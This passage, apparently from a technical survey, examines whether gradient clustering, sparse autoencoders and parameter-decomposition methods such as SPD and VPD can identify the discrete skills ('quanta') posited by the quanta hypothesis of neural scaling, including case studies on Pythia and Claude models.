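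Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a problem with the sampling when they applied the standard procedure for a closely related measurement to Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The altered models were supposed to stay close to the original, but the procedure changed each weight by several times its own size, and the predictions changed too. When they restricted the changes enough to preserve the predictions, the results reflected only the restriction, not the model. If the same happens with susceptibilities, measurements on large models may describe networks that no longer work like the original. Researchers have nevertheless used this family of methods on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on another model with 9 billion.

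Ji and colleagues also tested whether gradients reveal the parts of a model that carry out a skill. They used ablations and similar interventions to find a circuit in Pythia-1B for matching nested brackets. They then followed all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers through 154 snapshots of training. At each snapshot, they compared a measure based on the average squared gradient of each component's weights with how removing the component affected the model's predictions.

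Changes in the two quantities from one snapshot to the next had a median rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model. The size of the gradients therefore shows fairly well when the model's components become more important for matching brackets, but it is a poor indication of which components do. Two other measures of the network's sensitivity were more specific to individual components. QDG uses the direction of gradients and ignores their size, so the test doesn't settle the case against it. But the test was possible only because Ji and colleagues had first identified the circuit by other means.

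## Comparing quanta with features found in activations

Gradient clustering groups tokens, but researchers still have to work out which part of the model each group depends on. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the model's activations into a long list of properties, only a few of which are present on any one token. If these are the properties the model really uses, the list might also be a list of quanta.

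### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that researchers train on the activations of a trained language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

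The autoencoder has a dictionary of $F$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_F$, usually far more than the activations have dimensions. It approximates an activation vector $x$ by adding up some of these directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$, which the autoencoder calculates with a detector $e_i$ and a threshold set by $c_i$. A direction together with its detector is called a latent, and a latent fires on a token if its strength is above zero. Many researchers call latents features, but we use both words because it is unclear whether each latent corresponds to exactly one property that the model represents.

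If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the latents. With more directions than dimensions, there are usually infinitely many ways to build the same vector, and the penalty favours those in which few latents fire.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token. One latent in the largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although its dictionary was trained only on activations from text. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could come from very rare features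 or from structure that a sum of fixed directions can't capture well.

### Why features might be quanta

Features resemble quanta in that a model has a great many of them and uses only a few at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) makes the comparison precise for an idealised case in which every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and the $k$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, as quanta do in the quanta model. Each feature needs only one latent, so the best sparse autoencoder with $N$ latents represents the $N$ most common features. Its loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as a language model's loss does in the quanta model.

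Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern for the chemical elements. Larger dictionaries had latents for elements that smaller ones lacked, and these latents appeared roughly in order of how often the elements are mentioned in text.

All three dictionaries describe the same language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which didn't learn any chemistry between the first dictionary and the third. The pattern resembles a quanta sequence because autoencoders learn common things first. This is good evidence that the activations contain many features with very different frequencies, but it doesn't show in what order the language model learned them, or whether it learned each one in a single jump.

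If latents were quanta, we could also estimate $\alpha$ by counting how often each latent fires. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath did this for Google's published autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the firing frequencies had a slope of −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They suggest this would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should be $-(\alpha+1)$, which gives $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43, and the quanta model needs a positive $\alpha$. The two slopes should also agree if both dictionaries list the same features in order of frequency and the autoencoders don't differ in other ways. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath warn that latents may not match features one to one, which would distort the frequencies.

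More basically, a feature is something the model represents, whereas a quantum is something it can do. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, but cautioned that knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying, or from actually lying. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on tokens where knowing about the bridge doesn't improve the prediction, so its firing frequency doesn't measure a quantum's use frequency. And if latents were quanta, a typical token would involve dozens or hundreds of them, whereas the simplest quanta model assumes one per token.

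### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, it adds new latents and also splits some of the old ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary characters.

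We can't easily tell which dictionary is right. Base64 may be one feature that the larger dictionary split needlessly, or it may be three features that the smaller dictionary had room to represent with only one latent. As with gradient clustering, the number of units found depends on how many the researcher asked for.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary could be a complete list of indivisible features. They combined dictionaries of different sizes and found them incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the *directions* of a first one and found that a direction in a large dictionary is often a combination of directions that a smaller dictionary lists separately. A larger dictionary can therefore contain bigger units as well as smaller ones.

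The penalty on strength helps to explain this. Suppose a model represents "French" and "question" along two perpendicular directions, and both are present with a strength of 3. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 6, while a single "French question" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same vector with a strength of 4.24. If French questions are common enough, giving them their own latent lowers the autoencoder's loss, even if the language model always handles the language and the type of sentence separately.

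So a latent can look like a single concept without being a single unit of the model. Leask and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful, and suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. That may be enough for finding out whether a model represents a certain topic, but the quanta hypothesis needs a definite list of quanta whose frequencies we could measure. Researchers who decompose a model's weights instead of its activations hope to avoid feature splitting.

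### Features that form curves

A single direction can represent how strongly a property is present, but some properties have a different structure, such as a cycle. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Michaud and others reported that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle suits the days because Sunday is next to Monday, and moving two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. Researchers call such a curve or surface in the activations a feature manifold.

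A circle representing the days of the week could be counted as one circle, two axes or seven days. An autoencoder doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because its dictionary consists of straight directions. If activations can lie anywhere on a circle and only one latent may fire at a time, 4 evenly spaced latents give an average squared error of 18% of the activation's squared length. With 8 latents the error is 5%, and with 24 it is 0.6%. The error falls gradually as latents are added, so there is no natural number at which to stop.

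When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss until the dictionary had dozens, each firing on its own small arc. They worried that large dictionaries might use most of their latents to divide a few common manifolds more and more finely, and miss rarer features altogether.

To see when this would happen, they adapted Ari Brill's theory of neural scaling and treated the latents as a budget. Suppose that one very common feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, and that all the others need only one latent each. The $n$-th latent on the manifold then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(\beta+1)}$, while a latent for the $k$-th discrete feature reduces it in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The best dictionary keeps these two gains equal, so

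$$n \propto k^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of latents on the manifold grows faster than the number of features the dictionary finds. For example, at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, finding twice as many features takes about 2.6 times as many latents on the manifold. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all described one manifold.

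The total loss still follows a power law, with an exponent of $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$. An autoencoder's scaling law therefore can't show whether the features are discrete, for much the same reason that a language model's scaling law can't show whether its skills are discrete.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath couldn't determine whether real dictionaries have this problem. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, which would be low enough to cause it, but those artificial features all had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which is probably more realistic, extra latents stopped helping the autoencoder after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. If many latents shared a small manifold, we would also expect large numbers of them to have nearly identical directions, but they didn't find this in dictionaries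 for a Gemma model.

### How Claude knows when to break a line

Gradient clustering found that a small Pythia model had a skill for predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model from Anthropic, uses a manifold to do the same task.

The task is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, not letters. Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters, and the current one has 42 so far, ending in "also called". Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. To do this, it needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum line length, and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues broke ordinary prose into lines of 15 to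 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku generally predicted the breaks correctly.

The researchers first searched a dictionary of 10 million latents and found ten that fire at different points in a line. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and the ranges get wider further along the line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among them, and the ten latents marked places along the curve.

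The twisting is a compromise between placing the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own direction. On a line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over a huge range. Separate directions would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through only six dimensions keeps distant counts apart and lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them.

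Gurnee and colleagues describe four main steps:

1. **Counting the characters.** Attention heads in the first two layers use the previous line break as a reference point. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the break, assuming about four characters per token, and corrects it if those tokens are unusually long or short. The sum of these estimates traces out the curve.
2. **Finding the line width.** A partly different set of heads counts the characters between earlier line breaks, which gives a second curve.
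3. **Comparing the two.** Other heads rotate the curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. They respond strongly when the line is almost full. Haiku uses several of these heads with different offsets, because a single one may give almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17.
4. **Deciding.** Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word vary along perpendicular directions. A flat boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't.

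To check this account, the researchers deleted the six dimensions of the character count from an early layer. The loss rose considerably only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed whether the model predicted a line break. The model also stopped predicting the break when they inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of changes to computer code. Some of the counting heads then attended to this symbol as well as to the last line break.

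### One skill or many parts

The ablation is encouraging for the quanta hypothesis because it suggests that part of the skill is separate from most of what the model does. But the skill isn't indivisible in function, because knowing the line width and the character count is useful for more than one skill. Haiku also has latents for how much room was left on a line that ended early. If 8 characters were left, the next word was probably too long to fit, which helps the model predict the first word of the next line.

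We could call each step a quantum, but a model can also count more or less precisely. The five main heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. A rough count helps to predict line breaks, and a more precise one helps more, so there is no obvious point at which a model goes from lacking this ability to having it. But Gurnee and colleagues studied only the finished model, so their results don't rule out that a model acquires most of the precision in one short phase of training.

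The researchers conclude that the ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The latents made the discovery possible, since the researchers' first attempts without them had failed. But describing every interaction between separate latents makes the mechanism look needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". For the quanta hypothesis, this means a long list of discrete features can come from a simpler and more continuous mechanism.

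The example also provides some evidence against the idea that dictionaries divide manifolds endlessly. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, so the larger ones did not simply cut the curve into smaller pieces. They did find some splitting of another kind. Three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, but one fired more on long lines and another fired mainly when the line was nearly full.

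### What larger models add

The same skill thus appears in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and in a commercial model, as we would expect if larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones. The evidence would be stronger if we also knew how the small model performs the skill. A cluster of gradients shows that a skill exists but not how it works, and the small model might, for example, just count tokens.

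*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up, looked for the counting mechanism in openly available models and reported latents that fire most strongly at particular positions in a line, much like those in Haiku. This suggests that different models learn similar representations. However, its comparison of models shows that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Architecture and training data can matter too, so we can't place this skill at a fixed point in a sequence that every model follows as it grows.

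In his 2026 post, Michaud distinguishes three views of what scaling adds to a model, and they have very different implications for understanding large models.

In the picture closest to the quanta model, a larger model keeps the mechanisms of a smaller one and adds increasingly rare ones. Research on small models would then remain useful, because the larger model would still rely mostly on their mechanisms for ordinary text. The new mechanisms would be hard to find because ordinary text seldom requires them. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. Most of these had probably failed to learn anything, but a latent for a very rare mechanism would also be classed as dead. Researchers would have to guess what a large model might have learned and search for text that requires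 it.

Alternatively, larger models may entirely replace the mechanisms found in smaller ones. A small model might use common phrases to make the same prediction that a large model makes by computing the answer. Findings from small models could then be misleading about larger ones, and researchers would have to study each new generation almost from scratch. There would also be no single quanta sequence shared by models of different sizes.

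The remaining possibility is that larger models gain mechanisms that are useful all the time but hard to learn, perhaps because they need many parameters or depend on other skills. Researchers could find these mechanisms in ordinary text, without searching for rare topics. But the mechanisms might be complicated, and small models wouldn't contain simpler versions to study first. Models would also no longer learn mechanisms in order of how often they are used. The loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which fits this picture but also fits the first one if most tokens depend on many quanta.

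We could try to decide between these pictures by training dictionaries on a small and a large model and checking how often the latents found only in the large model fire. If they fire rarely, larger models mainly add rare mechanisms. If they fire often, the large model has either replaced old mechanisms or gained new ones that are widely useful. Feature splitting complicates this test, since a latent may have no counterpart in the small model only because the two dictionaries divided the same features differently.

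## Splitting a model's weights into components

Gradient clustering puts each token in a single group, although most tokens probably depend on several skills. A sparse autoencoder allows several features per token, but it divides up the activations and leaves the weights alone. A newer family of methods divides the weights themselves. They write a model's whole list of parameters, $\theta$, as a sum

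$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

where each $P_c$ is a list as long as $\theta$, known as a parameter component. The goal is to find components of which the model needs only a few on any input. One token can then use several components, and one component can help on many different tokens.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They expect this fact to correspond to one vector in parameter space, even though it may involve many neurons in several layers. When the model uses the fact, changing the parameters along this vector changes the output. On all other inputs, subtracting the vector would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

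A quantum that is indivisible in structure would have the same property, so if these methods worked perfectly, their components would be good candidates for quanta. We could then measure how often the model uses each quantum by counting the tokens on which it needs that quantum.

### What counts as a good decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to write a list of numbers as a sum. Braun and colleagues ask for the first three of these properties, and later work added the last:

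- **Faithful:** the components add up to the model's parameters.
- **Minimal:** the model needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simple:** each component contains as little machinery as possible. Without this condition, the whole model would qualify as one big component.
- **Sufficient:** the components that an input needs produce the right output whichever of the other components we switch off, fully or partly.

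A small invented example shows how they work. Take one weight matrix that turns two numbers into two others, and split it as follows:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

$A$ responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and $B$ only to their difference. Both are rank-one matrices, the simplest nonzero kind. A rank-one matrix measures how much of one pattern is in its input and outputs a fixed pattern scaled by that amount.

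| Input | Output of $W$ | Part from $A$ | Part from $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |

The first input needs only $A$, the second only $B$, and the third needs both, like a polygenic token. Splitting $W$ into its two columns would be just as faithful and simple, but the first two inputs would then need both pieces. Which split is better depends on the inputs the network receives.

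The last property rules out splits that contain memorised answers. Suppose we add a third piece, $S$, which is the first column of $W$ with zeros beside it, and a fourth piece, $-S$, to cancel it. The four pieces still add up to $W$. On the input (1, 0), $S$ alone gives the correct output of (3, 1), so every input in the table seems to need just one piece. But $S$ is a memorised answer for one input, and the original network contains no such part. We can detect this by leaving $S$ on for an input that supposedly doesn't need it. On the input (1, 1), $A$ and $S$ together give (7, 5) instead of (4, 4). The split into $A$ and $B$ passes this test, because $B$ contributes nothing on (1, 1) however strongly we leave it on.

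### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues called their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It builds on the same information as gradient clustering, but compares each input with the components instead of with other inputs. If $f$ is one of the model's outputs, removing component $P_c$ changes it by approximately

$$f(\theta) - f(\theta - P_c) \approx \nabla f \cdot P_c$$

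so a single gradient gives a rough estimate of how much every component matters. APD picks the components with the largest estimates, adds them up, and runs the model with only those parameters. Training adjusts the components until this reduced model gives the same output as the full one. It also keeps their sum close to the original parameters, and penalises components that use more layers or higher-rank matrices than necessary.

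In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey extended gradient clustering more directly in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, looks for a set of directions in parameter space such that, for any input, a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the gradient.

L3D measures how each parameter would change the difference between the model's output on one input and its output on another, chosen at random, rather than how it would change the ordinary loss. One problem with Quanta Discovery from Gradients is that the loss gradient nearly vanishes on tokens the model predicts almost perfectly. L3D should avoid this because two randomly chosen outputs usually differ, however good the model is.

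Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on a tiny network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the one Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. L3D found five directions, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for its feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are present at once. They also report preliminary results on a real transformer and an image-recognition network. L3D's directions don't have to add up to the model's weights, so they indicate which weight changes would affect the outputs for which inputs, but they don't divide the whole network into parts.

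### Ablating the pieces

APD had practical problems that made it unusable on language models. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components an average input should need, and a wrong guess spoiled the result. APD also relied on gradients, which don't reliably predict the effect of removing a component completely.

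Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (June 2025) addressed all three in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers fully describe one of its subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can in principle separate computations that are in superposition.

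Instead of estimating importance from gradients, SPD trains a second network to predict it. For every subcomponent and input, this network gives a number $g$ between 0 and 1, called the causal importance. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on, and one with an importance of 0.6 anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Training rewards the model for giving its original output in spite of these random ablations, and penalises high importances. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if the output suffers without it. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the small artificial networks that APD had been tested on, and in two harder ones that APD could hardly handle.

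Random ablations can miss a cheat like $S$ and $-S$. If both are partly on, their effects mostly cancel, and with many such pairs the leftover errors partly cancel too. With 100 pairs that all push the output in the same direction, random ablation typically produces an error only about four times the full effect of one pair. Deliberately switching on every $S$ and switching off every $-S$ would produce an error 100 times the full effect of one pair.

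This is the main idea behind VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. At each training step, an optimiser searches for the combination of ablations that damages the output most, though it may only ablate subcomponents to the extent that their predicted importance allows. Let $F_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all tokens in a batch, where $p$ is a positive constant. If every importance is 0 or 1, $F_c$ is simply the number of tokens that need subcomponent $c$. Leaving out constants used for averaging, VPD minimises

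$$\beta_1 D_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\sum_c F_c + \beta_4 \sum_c F_c\log_2(1+F_c) + \beta_5\,\Big\|W-\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}\Big\|^2$$

$D_{\text{worst}}$ and $D_{\text{random}}$ measure how much the model's predictions change under the worst and the random ablations. The third term keeps the number of necessary subcomponents low. The last term, summed over all the matrices, keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. VPD assigns any difference to a remainder that it must always be able to ablate.

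The fourth term is new in VPD. The researchers found that two unrelated mechanisms sometimes shared the same rank-one matrix, usually with one responding to positive signals and the other to negative ones. The term gives a subcomponent that is needed on 1,000 tokens a penalty of $1{,}000\log_2 1{,}001 \approx 9{,}970$. If two subcomponents are each needed on a different 500 of those tokens, their penalties total about 8,970, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty by 10%.

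### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They decomposed 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, for each token.

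It is less clear whether those 205 are really enough. The researchers compared the loss with different subcomponents left on, and estimated how much of the original training compute would have produced a model with the same loss:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, and a random amount of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
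| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase of 0.23 nats raises the model's loss to its level at an early stage of training. Under the quanta hypothesis, a model learns many rare skills late in training, so a decomposition could miss thousands of them and still reproduce most predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the figures compare well with those for a sparse autoencoder that replaced the activations of just one layer of GPT-4, which raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

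The loss is also lower when the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents are partly on than when they are all off, so together they must contribute something useful, even if each contributes very little on a given token.

The decomposition only partly withstands deliberate attack. The researchers searched for the combination of ablations that most changed the model's predictions, and measured the change using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, when almost nothing remained of the original predictions. They say they would like more robustness, but they argue against requiring complete robustness. Circuits in superposition always interfere slightly, so an attacker who can combine thousands of tiny effects may break even a correct decomposition. The researchers have no rule for how much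 robustness is enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model for comparison. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Some transcoders imitate one layer, and others write to several. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the final predictions and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When both had the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its results depended less on the objective.

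To measure how understandable the subcomponents are, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. This test shows that a subcomponent responds to a recognisable kind of text, which is only part of what we want to know about a skill.

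### Does the number of pieces stay fixed?

Gradient clustering returns as many groups as the user asks for, and sparse autoencoders split their features when the dictionary grows. VPD seems to avoid this. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, from about 19,000 to 156,000. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

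Splitting one mechanism into several specialised versions would make each input look simpler, but the unused versions would spoil the output whenever an ablation left them on. Such splits therefore have no advantage under VPD.

The stable number of subcomponents is one of the more encouraging results for the quanta hypothesis, which requires a definite list of skills. VPD's subcomponents also have very different frequencies, as quanta should. In the second attention layer, one is important on more than 99% of tokens and another on 16%, while a third responds mainly to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there". But the fourth term in VPD's loss penalises common subcomponents more heavily than rare ones, which could change the distribution of frequencies. The stable count is also of rank-one pieces, many of which can belong to the same skill.

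### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. But a subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer, and most subcomponents in this model do.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and moves information from the tokens whose keys match best. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, which also splits the matching into pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. In the second layer, one pair is responsible for attending to the previous token. Its query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. The pair acts in more than one head, but head 1 does most of the attending, so the usual analysis would call it the "previous token head". When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent,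 attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attend to them. Ablating other query subcomponents had little effect.

This suggests that the real unit is the pair, not the head. It also supports the earlier suspicion that the first half of an induction circuit has other uses, since this model looks at the previous token nearly all the time.

Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only if "it" or "there" came before. It works with two keys, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both query-key pairs therefore detect phrases such as "it is". Neither a query nor a key does anything without a partner, so no single subcomponent here is a useful skill. It is also unclear whether the two pairs should count as one quantum or two, because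 they share a query but respond to partly different phrases.

### How the model predicts "her"

In one case study, the model reads "The princess lost" and gives "her" a probability of 58.6% as the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this one prediction and traced how they influence each other. Two main pathways lead to the answer:

1. An early layer recognises "princess" as female. The last attention layer then moves this information to the next position, where the model has to predict what follows "lost". It uses the general habit of attending to the previous token.
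2. The third MLP layer recognises "lost" as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

Removing one subcomponent at the end of the first pathway changed the model's first choice from "her" to "his". This is a good example of a polygenic prediction, because one set of parts predicts that a pronoun will follow and another determines its gender. The model can still predict a pronoun after losing the parts that determine its gender.

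The number of subcomponents the prediction needs depends on the test. With everything else switched off, six were enough, and they raised the probability of "her" to 89.5%. But when an adversary could turn the others partly on, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six could promote the right answer but not suppress competing ones. A search that accounted for such attacks kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 44.3% under attack.

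For "The prince lost", the same search kept 160 subcomponents to predict "his". Of the 150 from the first sentence, 95 appeared again at the same position. The six most important subcomponents for "prince" were less tied to gender than those for "princess". With only the six for "prince" switched on, the model predicted "his" for the princess too, so it seems to treat "his" as the default. A model that works this way doesn't need a separate skill for each pronoun, although anyone identifying skills by their results would probably list two.

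The invented Marie Curie example, with its three steps, looks very simple next to these numbers. If the 150 subcomponents were quanta, even a simple pronoun would depend on far more quanta than anyone could detect from a loss curve. Quanta could instead be larger units, but then someone has to decide which subcomponents belong together.

### Editing one piece by hand

It should be possible to change a skill that is indivisible in structure without affecting the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the pattern that one of these subcomponents writes with the one that makes "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

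They compared this hand edit with ordinary training of a small addition to the same matrix. Training on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit did. Training on only ten examples did better than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but worse on text in general. The hand edit needed the decomposition but no training examples of its own.

The result shows that at least one piece is fairly separate from the rest of the model. But the researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to be used only for them, and they call the example cherry-picked. Producing emoticons is also a very local behavior. We can't infer that they could edit arithmetic or knowledge of French in the same way.

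### Are the pieces quanta?

A subcomponent is usually too small to be a quantum, because it belongs to a single matrix, while even a simple skill involves several matrices and often several layers. The SPD paper dealt only with artificial networks in which the correct groups of subcomponents were obvious, and Bushnaq and colleagues left the general problem of grouping them for later.

The VPD paper proposes a way to group subcomponents automatically. It merges those that tend to be important on the same tokens, as long as this makes the overall description shorter. One resulting group contains subcomponents from the second and third attention layers that all respond mainly to opening angle brackets. But the researchers rarely used the groups, because they found that most subcomponents made sense on their own. They also say they didn't tune the method carefully.

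When the fragments are grouped, the number of groups again depends on the researcher's choice, because a constant in the method sets the balance between having fewer groups and having simpler ones. The number of skills may therefore be unstable even if the number of fragments is fairly stable.

The method also looks only at subcomponents that are important at the same position in the text. An induction head's query and key work at different positions, so they might never end up in the same group, even though induction heads are the best-known example of a quantum. Other researchers had already found induction heads with SPD in a toy transformer, so SPD can probably find the separate pieces.

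Some subcomponents may also be too large. The one that recognises "princess" as female responds to women's names and related words, but it is also important in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. A rank-one matrix can do more than one thing. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an artificial network in which eight circuits share the same neurons and add up to a single rank-one matrix, although only one circuit is active at a time.

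The method also assumes part of what we want to find out, which is that the model doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. It then searches for a division in which each input needs very few, so the finding that a typical token needs only 2% of the pieces is partly a result of the search. The real evidence is how well the model works with only those pieces, and so far it works about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The researchers say that calling the components the model's true mechanisms presupposes that real networks have such mechanisms. They also say that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest that a future method might describe the same prediction at several levels of detail, using more pieces for more accuracy. If so, the number of quanta a token needs would depend on the accuracy wanted.

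Extending VPD to much larger models may be difficult. The network that predicts importances has about 400 million parameters in its eight layers, six times as many as the entire model it helps explain. Bushnaq and colleagues want to make this network and the search for damaging ablations more efficient.

These decompositions describe a finished model, so they can't show whether it learned each skill in one jump. To investigate this, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training step, which is a small movement in parameter space, as a combination of the finished model's subcomponents. If the model learned a skill in one jump, most of the movement along that skill's subcomponents should fall within a short phase of training. But if language models learn as the parity networks did, the movement would begin well before the predictions improve.

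## Keeping or removing a single skill

If a skill is indivisible in structure, we should be able to remove it from a model without breaking anything else, or keep it and remove the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tried something similar in their emoticon edit, but that example was hand-picked. Other researchers have tried to isolate skills they chose in advance, mostly by removing neurons, attention heads or single weights.

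### Necessary, sufficient and separable

Suppose a model uses three parts to answer questions about countries:

| Part removed | Can it still name capitals? | Can it still name currencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the country | No | No |
| Looking up the capital | No | Yes |
| Looking up the currency | Yes | No |

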